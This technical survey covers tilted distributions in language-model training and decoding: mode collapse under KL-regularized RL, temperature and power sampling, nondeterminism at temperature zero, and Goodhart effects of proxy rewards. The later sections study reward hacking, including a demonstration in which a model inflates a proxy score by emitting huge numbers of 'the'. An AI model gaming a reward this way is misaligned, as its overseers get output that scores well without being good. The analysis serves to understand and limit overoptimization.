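Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 60% and 20%, and a wrong one has the remaining 20%. By the time the wrong answer falls to 1%, the odds between the correct ones have risen from 3 to 1 to about 10 to 1. When it reaches 0.01%, they are about 95 to 1. The odds grow more slowly as the model makes fewer mistakes, because the advantages shrink towards zero.

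Every distribution over the correct answers has the same expected reward, so this objective does not by itself make collapse unavoidable. Sinha and colleagues call collapse unavoidable under this objective, which is true for their idealized training process. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) similarly overstate the point in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, claiming that any optimum without an entropy bonus must put all its probability on a single answer. A KL penalty breaks the tie, and its exact optimum keeps the odds of 3 to 1.

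As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. Training then has a fixed point where probabilities are proportional to rewards, so answers with equal rewards become equally likely whatever q was. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, standard GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version covered all four.

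### Is the target itself too narrow?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the lack of variety to the objective. They argue that p_β is already concentrated under common settings, so even a perfect algorithm would produce little variety. Both of their reasons follow from the formula for the odds between two options. First, a penalty weight of 0.001 makes β 1,000, so a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds over another by about 22,000. Second, answers with equal rewards keep their base odds at every β.

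The first reason is enough to explain a collapse with graded rewards, but I don't think it explains what people observe with pass-or-fail rewards. There, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is greater than 1. The correct answers therefore stay as varied as they were in the base model, and pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, goes up for every k. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) proves a similar result, that the ideal objective makes every correct mode more likely.

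Trained models behave differently from the exact optimum. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that pass@k frequently falls even though single-attempt accuracy improves. Dymetman cites cases where pass@k fell below the base model's level. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measures variety among correct answers only. For a Qwen-2.5 model, GRPO lowered one such score from 0.59 to 0.38 on a set of school mathematics problems, and the score also fell on the five other benchmarks. The exact optimum would cause neither change, so both must come from how training departs from it.

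GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the objective does not spread probability more evenly. Their method raises the reward of rare correct answers until all correct answers are equally likely under the target. The bonus is the logarithm of the ratio between the base probabilities, divided by β. If two correct answers have base probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, adding log(9)/β to the reward of the second makes the two equally likely at every β. They report more varied outputs with no loss of quality, for language models and for models that design molecules.

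### Where training departs from the optimum

Researchers have found other causes of lost variety besides limited models and the pull towards the leading answer. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* attributes the loss to finite batches. A model that is already confident rarely samples its less common correct answers, so training seldom reinforces them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) focuses on questions that the model already solves reliably. Further updates on these questions can't improve its coverage but still concentrate probability on its most likely answers. Updating only on questions with no observed successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, so the usual decline isn't inevitable.

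Some of the loss may be unrelated to rewards. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) fine-tuned a language model, Olmo-7B, on worked solutions in different styles. The model increasingly concentrated on a few styles when the solutions varied only between problems, but it largely kept its coverage when individual problems had varied solutions.

The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the theory. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training software implements the KL term. An estimate of the divergence can be right on average while its gradient is wrong. One common estimator, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, gives the correct gradient if the software subtracts it from the reward. But if the software adds it to the loss and differentiates it, its gradient averages to zero, so there is effectively no penalty and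 β is infinite whatever value the user sets.

GRPO uses a different estimator in the loss. According to Shah and colleagues' formula, its average gradient for each token is that of KL(q‖π), which reverses the arguments of the intended penalty. For a single-token answer, the optimum is then proportional to q(x)/(λ − r(x)), where λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. The probability of a wrong answer falls only roughly as 1/β. With a base success rate of 10% and β = 100, the model would still be wrong 0.9% of the time, whereas p_β would be wrong less than once in 10⁴² answers. In both cases, answers with equal rewards keep their base odds relative to each other.

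Shah and colleagues tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found that the version with the correct gradient gave better results, both on mathematics like that in training and on science questions from other fields. Some of the incorrect versions made training unstable.

High β can also raise a model's confidence more than its reliability. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

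### Aiming at the limit directly

KL(π‖limit) is infinite for every language model, but KL(limit‖π) is usually finite. KL(limit‖π) penalizes the model for giving too little probability to any correct answer that the base model would produce. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies the same idea to a Boltzmann target. It calls the exact version intractable and instead compares the model with the target within each group of sampled answers.

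With pass-or-fail rewards, we can sample from the limit directly by drawing answers from the base model and discarding the wrong ones. This method, described at the beginning of this section, again takes an average of 1/v draws per correct answer. It is practical when a training example takes ten draws, but usually not when it takes a million.

If the model can't represent the limit, it can make many errors even when KL(limit‖π) is minimized exactly. In the three-token language, the bigram model that minimizes this divergence covers all nine correct sequences, but only 39% of its samples are correct. The model trained at high β is almost always correct but covers only one of the nine.

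*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of divergences that lie between the two orders of KL. One parameter determines how much the training favours coverage over accuracy. On a benchmark of theorems to prove in the proof-checking language Lean, the method had better coverage than all the earlier methods it was compared with, and changing the parameter traded coverage against the accuracy of single attempts.

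## What does "temperature zero" mean in a language model?

In the algorithms above, the temperature controls how strongly a reward counts. Language models also have a temperature setting that the user chooses when generating text, but it involves no reward.

A language model samples each token from a softmax over its logits. The temperature T divides the logits, so the probability of a token is proportional to exp(logit/T). The logits take the place of rewards and β = 1/T, although a token with a high logit is a likely continuation and not necessarily a good one. At T = 1 this gives the model's own probabilities, and any other T raises them to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 get 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 0.1.

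At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software handles this case with a separate rule. As *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes, the program normally takes the token with the highest logit at each step, which is greedy decoding. This matches the softmax limit as T approaches 0 unless two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

### The top token may not start the most probable text

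Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the second token is C or D with equal probability, and after B it is always E. The texts AC and AD each have probability 0.3, and BE has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it cannot produce BE, the most probable text.

Lowering the temperature makes BE even less likely. To favour it, one has to sharpen the distribution over whole texts. If q(x) is the model's probability for the whole text x, the power distribution raises q(x) to a power α and rescales once, over all texts. With α = 1/T, the two methods compare as follows:

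| α | Probability of BE, temperature 1/α at each token | Probability of BE, power distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1 |

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a short proof that the methods differ because temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every step, by a factor that depends on the text so far. At α = 2, squaring the probabilities of AC, AD and BE gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16. Temperature sampling also squares the second token's probabilities after A, giving 0.25 each, but then rescales them to 0.5. This doubles the weights of AC and AD to 0.18 each, while BE stays at 0.16.

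*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) derives the factor that temperature sampling leaves out. Sampling from the power distribution one token at a time requires multiplying each token's probability, raised to the power α, by the sum of the probabilities of all possible completions, each also raised to the power α. In the example with α = 2, this sum is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. It has the same role as the long-run value of an action in a Markov decision process. Temperature sampling and power sampling agree on the last token because there is nothing left to complete. For earlier tokens, the number of completions grows exponentially with the remaining length, so computing the factor exactly is impractical.

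The power distribution is also a tilted distribution, with log q(x) as the reward and β = α − 1. As the temperature goes to zero, it concentrates on the most probable text.

### Does sharpening whole texts help?

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested whether a base model could match one trained by reinforcement learning if they sampled from its power distribution. They used a version of the Metropolis method. It picks a random position in the text, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability. With α = 4, which worked best, the accuracies for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

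| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on two benchmarks and beat it on programming, although the GRPO training used only mathematics problems. But low temperature alone accounts for between two thirds and about three quarters of the gain over ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that their method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

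Later work made the sampling faster. Ji and colleagues estimate the missing factor from a few sampled completions and report comparable accuracy at more than ten times the speed. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial texts in parallel and is 7 to 40 times faster than the Metropolis method.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that these samplers reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. They think the samplers work by searching for probable texts. To test this, they generated 16 texts in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, kept only the four most probable and copied them. With Qwen2.5-7B, this search scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

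The gains also depend on the task. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that power sampling beat ordinary sampling by 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points on MATH500 for three models. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, power sampling was not consistently better than greedy decoding, and models trained by reinforcement learning did far better than both.

Power sampling can lower accuracy when a model solves a problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that it did so in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. For example, suppose that three different solutions reach the correct answer with probability 0.2 each, and one wrong solution has probability 0.3. The correct answer normally wins the vote. At α = 4, the wrong solution becomes about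 five times as probable as each correct one, so the wrong answer usually wins.

### Why the most probable text may be poor

The most probable text can be very different from the texts a model usually produces, because there are far more typical texts. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads.

Length also affects a text's probability, because each further token multiplies it by a number below 1. Suppose a translation model stops immediately with probability 0.001, and a good translation has 20 tokens with probability 0.6 each. The empty translation is then 27 times as probable as the good one, although it appears only once in 1,000 draws.

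In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed that searching for high-probability text with the language model GPT-2 produced bland and repetitive passages. The same year, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne ran an exact search on a translation model and found that the most probable output was an empty translation for more than half of the test sentences.

Similar problems still occur with the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it directly, which avoids the weaknesses of the samplers, but the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to very short outputs. The instruction-tuned version did not, and it scored 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% at low temperature. In the AIME experiments by Zhang and colleagues, power sampling raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

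### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different texts among 1,000 answers generated at temperature zero to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

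The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and its software chooses an order of additions that is fast for the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the same prompt can get slightly different logits each time.

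*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) had instead attributed the variation to parallel calculations that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gives the same result every time. When the company made the software add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

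Tiny rounding errors matter because an arbitrarily small change in the scores can change the argmax. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs reached the same point in a text. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts can diverge completely after such a switch.

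Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens in a model with half a billion parameters. They compared the model's top token at 32,640 positions when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), and in every case the two highest logits had been less than 0.05 apart. If changes at this rate were independent, about 85% of 1,000-token texts would contain at least one. In a comparison of number formats, the 16-bit format bfloat16 led to 320 changes and 32-bit numbers led to none.

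Repeating a test on the same machine may not reveal the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size made no difference at some text lengths. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a batch of 8 changed the output from token 58 onwards, but batches of 32 and 128 did not. Changing the number format has a larger effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) switched between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware, and 49% to 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark.

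These differences can affect benchmark scores. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME problems with twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With greedy decoding in bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy was the same in all of them.

Rounding also affects sampling at positive temperatures, but it changes the probabilities only slightly. A small change δ in one token's logit changes that token's probability p by about p·(1 − p)·δ/T. Consistent with this, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

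### Temperature and reward are separate dials

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* puts the two kinds of sharpening into one formula, the tempered and tilted distribution:

p_{α,β}(x) ∝ q(x)^α · exp(β·r(x)).

Here α is the inverse temperature of the base model and β is the inverse temperature for the reward. Setting α = 1 gives the tilted distribution p_β, and setting β = 0 gives the power distribution.

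Suppose a question has two possible answers, each a single token, so token-level and text-level temperature are the same. The common answer has base probability 0.9 and reward 0, and the rare one has base probability 0.1 and reward 1.

| α | β | Probability of the rare, high-reward answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.000006 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.9997 |

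Raising α alone makes the high-reward answer less likely. If α and β go to infinity together at a fixed ratio, the limit is the answer with the highest value of log q(x) + (β/α)·r(x). In this example, that is the high-reward answer only if β/α is greater than log 9, or about 2.2.

A workshop version of *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* measures the extremes on multiple-choice science questions, using a model that reads images and text. With β = 0, the model answered 63.4% of the questions correctly with ordinary sampling and 66.1% with greedy decoding. With α = 0 and β = ∞, the answers depended only on the reward, so their accuracy matched the reward's, which the experimenters varied from 0 to 100%. Tuning α and β on 200 questions generally gave better results than using the model or the reward alone.

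Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, derive the same two controls from an optimization problem. They maximize the chance that a text passes a test, while requiring a minimum of variety and limiting how implausible the texts may be under the base model. The solution samples each token in proportion to (p·exp(η·V))^(1/T), where p is the token's base probability, V scores how promising the text would be with that token added, and η weights that score. Lowering T at fixed η strengthens the effect of both p and V, which corresponds to raising α and β together.

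The same thing happens when a user lowers the temperature of a model trained with a reward. If training with a KL penalty reached its exact optimum, the model's probabilities already include the tilt exp(β·r), with the β used in training. Setting the temperature to zero then selects the model's most probable answer, which may not have the highest reward. In the two-answer example, training with β = 1 raises the probability of the high-reward answer from 10% to 23%, so at temperature zero the trained model always gives the other answer.

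## What happens to the true goal when the reward is only a proxy?

So far, a higher reward has counted as a better outcome. In practice, designers usually optimize a proxy, such as a learned model of human preferences, that only approximates what they care about. Write

r = V + X,

where r is the proxy reward, V is the true value and X is the error. The sampler responds only to r. Each option's probability changes with β at the rate p_β(x)·(r(x) − E[r]), so multiplying by V and adding up gives

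d/dβ of E[V] = Cov(V, r) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X),

with all averages taken under p_β. True value rises as long as higher proxy rewards go with higher true values among the options that the sampler currently draws. A strong correlation under q guarantees this only near β = 0.

### Independent errors

If the true value V and the error X are independent under q, the expected true value never falls as β rises. Since r = V + X, the weight exp(β·r) factors into exp(β·V)·exp(β·X), so tilting by the proxy tilts V and X separately and leaves them independent. V therefore has the same distribution as it would with an error-free reward, at every β for which the tilted distribution exists.

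Suppose V and X are normal with mean 0 and variances a and b. Then E[V] = β·a and E[X] = β·b, so the average true value grows without limit as β increases. The KL divergence from q is β²·(a + b)/2, so the error increases the divergence needed to reach a given true value. With a = b = 1 and β = 3, the proxy reward averages 6, the true value averages 3 and the divergence is 9 nats. An error-free reward would reach the same true value with 4.5 nats.

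Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same split for any single proxy score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. On average, a fraction a/(a + b) of the score is true value. They call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A normal error X can be correlated with the true value V. If V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, then E[V] = β·(a + c). As β grows, E[V] rises without bound if a + c is positive, stays at zero if a + c is zero, and falls without bound if a + c is negative. For instance, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each unit of β raises the expected proxy reward by 2 and lowers the expected true value by 0.5.

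*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the same model when the optimizer keeps only options with a proxy reward above m. The paper assumes a > b, which makes a + c positive. The average true value of the kept options then grows in proportion to m, although the correlation between proxy and true value among them shrinks like 1/m. A weak correlation among top-scoring options therefore doesn't show that further optimization is useless.

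### One flawed option

Suppose the proxy reward and the true value are both 0 for half of the ordinary options and both 1 for the other half. Another option, with a reference probability of one in a billion, has a proxy reward of 2 and a true value of −10.

| β | Probability of the flawed option | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
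| 10 | 0.00004 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 15 | 0.006 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 1.49 | −4.4 |
| 30 | 0.99995 | 2.00 | −10.0 |

The switch comes near β = 20, according to the crossover formula for rare options. A thousand draws at β = 10 would have only about a 4% chance of including the flawed option, so testing the sampler there would probably not reveal the problem.

If the flawed option had a true value of +10 instead, the probabilities would not change, but the true value would end at 10. When a finite list has a single top-scoring option, the limit is that option's true value, however good or bad.

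Rare flaws can also go unnoticed in best-of-n sampling until n is large. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a change confined to the top fraction δ of proxy scores alters the average true value by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the range of true values. For δ of one in a billion, this limit is 0.001% of the range at n = 10,000 and 63% at n = one billion. The paper concludes that testing on a finite pool of samples cannot guarantee that true value keeps rising at larger n.

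### Huge proxy rewards at almost no divergence

The flawed option takes over only after the sampler's divergence from q reaches about 20 nats. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that keeping the divergence small doesn't prevent such failures if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed (heavier than any exponential). No tilted distribution exists in that case, but if the proxy reward under q has a finite mean, then for any target and any positive divergence, some other distribution within that divergence of q has a mean proxy reward above the target.

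The proof constructs a distribution with a higher mean reward than q but little divergence from it. The construction raises the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t and scales down the other probabilities to compensate. Rewards above t average more than t, so they add at least about c to the mean. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/q(r > t)), which goes to zero as t grows because the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

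For example, suppose the probability that the reward exceeds s is 1/s² for s ≥ 1, so the mean is 2. Raising the probability of rewards above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ increases the mean to 202, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.0017 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above one billion to 10⁻⁷ instead gives the same mean with a KL divergence of 0.0000024 nats.

The average of a light-tailed true value can't change much when the divergence is this small. If V is normal with variance 1, a divergence of K nats can raise its average by at most √(2K), because exponentially tilting the distribution by V itself gives the largest increase for a given divergence. In the example, this limit is 0.06 at the first threshold and 0.002 at the second. The limit holds even if V and X are dependent.

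Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, which generate text one token at a time. The construction multiplies the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its reward. A language model can match any distribution over complete texts if each token has the right conditional probability, so a policy with these properties exists.

### What a very high score reveals

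Another way to optimize is to keep only options whose proxy reward is at least t, as a quantilizer does. Suppose that correct answers have V = 1, wrong ones have V = 0, and the proxy reward is V + X, where the error X is independent of V. A correct answer reaches the cutoff if X ≥ t − 1 and a wrong one if X ≥ t, so selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by P(X ≥ t − 1)/P(X ≥ t).

| Error | Cutoff 3 | Cutoff 6 | Cutoff 20 | Limiting share correct, from 50% |
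|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 17 | 290 | 310 million | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Chance of exceeding s is 1/s² | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1.11 | 50% |

The Laplace distribution has exponential tails on both sides. If the tails are heavier than exponential, a wrong answer is almost as likely as a correct one to get an extremely high score, so raising the cutoff eventually removes the benefit of selection.

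Gui and colleagues prove a general version for best-of-n when true values are bounded and errors are independent. As n grows, the distribution of the chosen option's true value approaches its distribution under q tilted by exp(λ·V), where λ is the rate at which the error's tail decays. For normal errors, λ is infinite, so the expected true value approaches its maximum. For Laplace errors with scale b, λ is 1/b and the expected true value levels off. For heavy-tailed errors, λ is zero and the expected true value returns to its average under q, so if any n improves on random choice, the expected true value must peak and then fall.

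Kwa and colleagues prove the two extreme cases for cutoffs with an unbounded V. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential in a suitably regular way, the average true value grows without limit as t rises. They prove this by comparing options with V below some level c to those with V above c + 1. The second group can pass the cutoff with an error at least 1 smaller, and this advantage grows without limit as t rises.

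If the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the kept options approaches its average under q as t grows. When t is large, the chance of passing hardly depends on V for ordinary values of V. Options with large V contribute almost nothing to the average, because one extreme error is much more likely than a moderately large error combined with a moderately large true value.

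Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 samples. When the proxy's errors were normally distributed, true value kept rising as n increased. In five of the six cases with lognormal or Student-t errors, true value peaked between roughly 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined; in the sixth, it peaked later. With errors from the much heavier-tailed Lévy distribution, true value never rose significantly.

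### Which policy does training find?

Kwa and colleagues also prove that, with a KL penalty, true value grows without limit as the penalty vanishes (β → ∞) if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper bound. This follows because tilting acts on V and X separately. But the result tacitly assumes that the tilted distribution exists at every β, which light tails don't guarantee. If V is standard normal and X is exponential with rate 1, β can't reach 1. As β approaches 1, the proxy reward goes to infinity while the true value rises only to 1.

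With heavy-tailed errors, many different sequences of policies drive the net payoff (reward minus penalty) to infinity. In some, the divergence vanishes and true value doesn't increase, while in others the divergence goes to infinity and true value may grow. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to follow the second kind if the penalty weight is fixed. They expect little or no gain in true value if the designers instead cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target, and in those cases true value has a finite ceiling.

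Kwa and colleagues demonstrated the danger of optimizing a proxy reward by training a language model with one billion parameters. They treated a reward model's score as the true value, then created the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how many times "the" appeared. The software adjusted the penalty for diverging from the original model to keep the divergence near a target. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few extra "the"s, but later produced enormous numbers of them and earned proxy rewards above one billion. They note that clipping the rewards would prevent this.

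A real reward has a maximum, so the tilted distribution exists, but heavy-tailed errors can still account for most of the divergence. Suppose true value V is normal with variance 1, and the independent error exceeds s with probability 1/s², up to a cap of one million. At β = 0.00004, nearly all draws have the maximum error and the divergence is 27.6 nats, but mean true value has risen by only 0.00004. At β = 1, it has risen by 1 and the divergence is 28.1 nats. Mean true value grows without bound as β → ∞ in this example, but a 20-nat limit on divergence would prevent almost all of that gain.

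### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

To investigate whether reward errors are light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues measured rewards from two open reward models. The first, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave approximately normally distributed rewards to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The second, Starling 7B-alpha, gave ambiguous results on random tokens, but its rewards for 16,000 responses by the chatbot Llama 2 7B were approximately normally distributed. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but samples of this size can't show what happens in the extreme tail.

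They therefore also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling rewards. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 and a reward of 2.2377, compared with 0.3329 for the chatbot's usual responses. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would have a divergence of 13.35 nats. Its expected reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019. (The paper prints 0.02571, which would be correct if the usual reward were −0.3329.) Keeping only the best of every 630,000 or so ordinary responses would have the same divergence and raise the reward far more. So this sequence doesn't provide a way to exploit the reward model at low divergence, but the search covered a tiny part of the space.

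### Errors that depend on the true value

The favourable results for light tails require the error to be independent of the true value V, which Kwa and colleagues say real reward models probably violate. They give an example in which V is normal with variance 1, the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and there is no error otherwise. The error averages zero at every V, but nearly all extreme proxy scores come from options with V between −1 and 1. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of the options that pass tends to 1, not 0 as they state, because options near V = 1 need the smallest errors to pass. That limit is still finite, whereas with independent normal errors the average would grow without bound.

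Gui and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are normal and their spread depends on the true value V, best-of-n selection approaches the value of V with the largest error spread as n grows. If the worst options have the noisiest scores, best-of-n therefore ends up worse than random choice. In four of their six simulations of this kind, true value peaked and then declined, in one case even though the proxy's rank accuracy was 83%.

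Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the case with only correct and wrong answers. Suppose that the proxy scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Tilting changes the log-odds of a correct answer by

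β·(μ_c − μ_w) − ½·β²·(σ_w² − σ_c²).

If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, then as β increases, accuracy rises to a peak at β = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w² − σ_c²) and then falls toward zero. With a mean difference of 1, standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, and a starting accuracy of 50%, accuracy peaks at 71% at β = 1.8, returns to 50% at β = 3.6 and falls to 12% at β = 5.

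Best-of-n follows the same pattern. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer's score catches up with the best correct one's at

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

This gives about 3,000 in the example, but the two top scores become equal at roughly 40,000, because the formula keeps only the leading term for the maximum of n normal draws. Whether a second sample helps depends on how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one, while the outcome at large n depends on the tails of the score distributions. We can therefore infer little about heavy optimization from a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers.

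Dependence between the error and the true value V can also make the harm from heavy-tailed errors worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where V is exponential with mean 1 and the largest errors go to options with the smallest V. The average true value of options with a proxy reward above m then falls towards 0, the lowest possible value, like 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. They conclude that lighter tails make the decline faster, which is true for a given cutoff m. However, fewer options pass that cutoff when the tail is lighter. The average true value is roughly equal to the fraction of options that pass, whatever b is, so the difference disappears when selections are equally strict.

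### Stopping at the peak

When expected true value rises and then falls as β increases, the best β is where its derivative, Cov(V, r), is zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the setting at which the derivative of expected true value is zero. For soft best-of-n, this setting is the β at which true value and proxy percentile have zero covariance. For ordinary best-of-n, it is n.

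Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded true value, expected true value either moves in only one direction or has a single turning point, but this is too general. Suppose that options with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 have true values 0, 1, 0 and 1, and that the last three have reference probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁸. Expected true value is 0.94 at β = 10, falls to 0.06 at β = 17 and rises to 0.9999 at β = 30. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version for best-of-n, in which expected true value has no more turning points than the curve of average true value against proxy percentile. If that curve has one peak, a search can safely stop when expected true value first declines, but otherwise it might stop too early.

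In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top scores, where they reversed the relationship. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples.

A second test used small proxy models, trained on the preferences of a larger reward model with up to 25% of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward peaked and then fell, a tuned β recovered the peak value. Where the proxy always opposed the true reward, the best β was zero. Tuning β requires access to true scores for at least one calibration.

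Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret of soft best-of-n, which is how far its expected true value falls short of the best possible. They rescale both rewards to be uniform between 0 and 1 under q, and prove that

regret ≤ √ε_β·(√C_r + √C_V) + 2·√(½·log(1 + (C_r − 1)/n)) + log(C_V)/β.

C_r is one over the reference probability of the option with the highest proxy reward, and C_V is one over that of the option with the highest true value. The error measure ε_β is (1/β)·log E_q[exp(β·(V − r)²)], which rises from the mean squared error at β = 0 to the largest squared error at β = ∞. Raising β therefore increases the bound's first term and decreases its last. If the largest error is much bigger than the typical one, the bound can be lowest at a finite β. If there is no error, the bound is lowest at β = ∞, which is ordinary best-of-n.

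The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose for choosing β for a language model. If the best options have reference probabilities of one in a million, √C_r + √C_V is 2,000, so the bound is below the maximum possible regret of 1 only if √ε_β is below 0.0005.

Aminian and colleagues generated up to 256 responses per prompt with a one-billion-parameter model and used another language model to judge harmlessness. With a strong reward model, harmlessness rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8 as the number of responses, n, increased. With a weak one, harmlessness fell under best-of-n at large n, and a finite β made the drop smaller, but all the scores stayed roughly between 0.48 and 0.52.

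### Measured overoptimization

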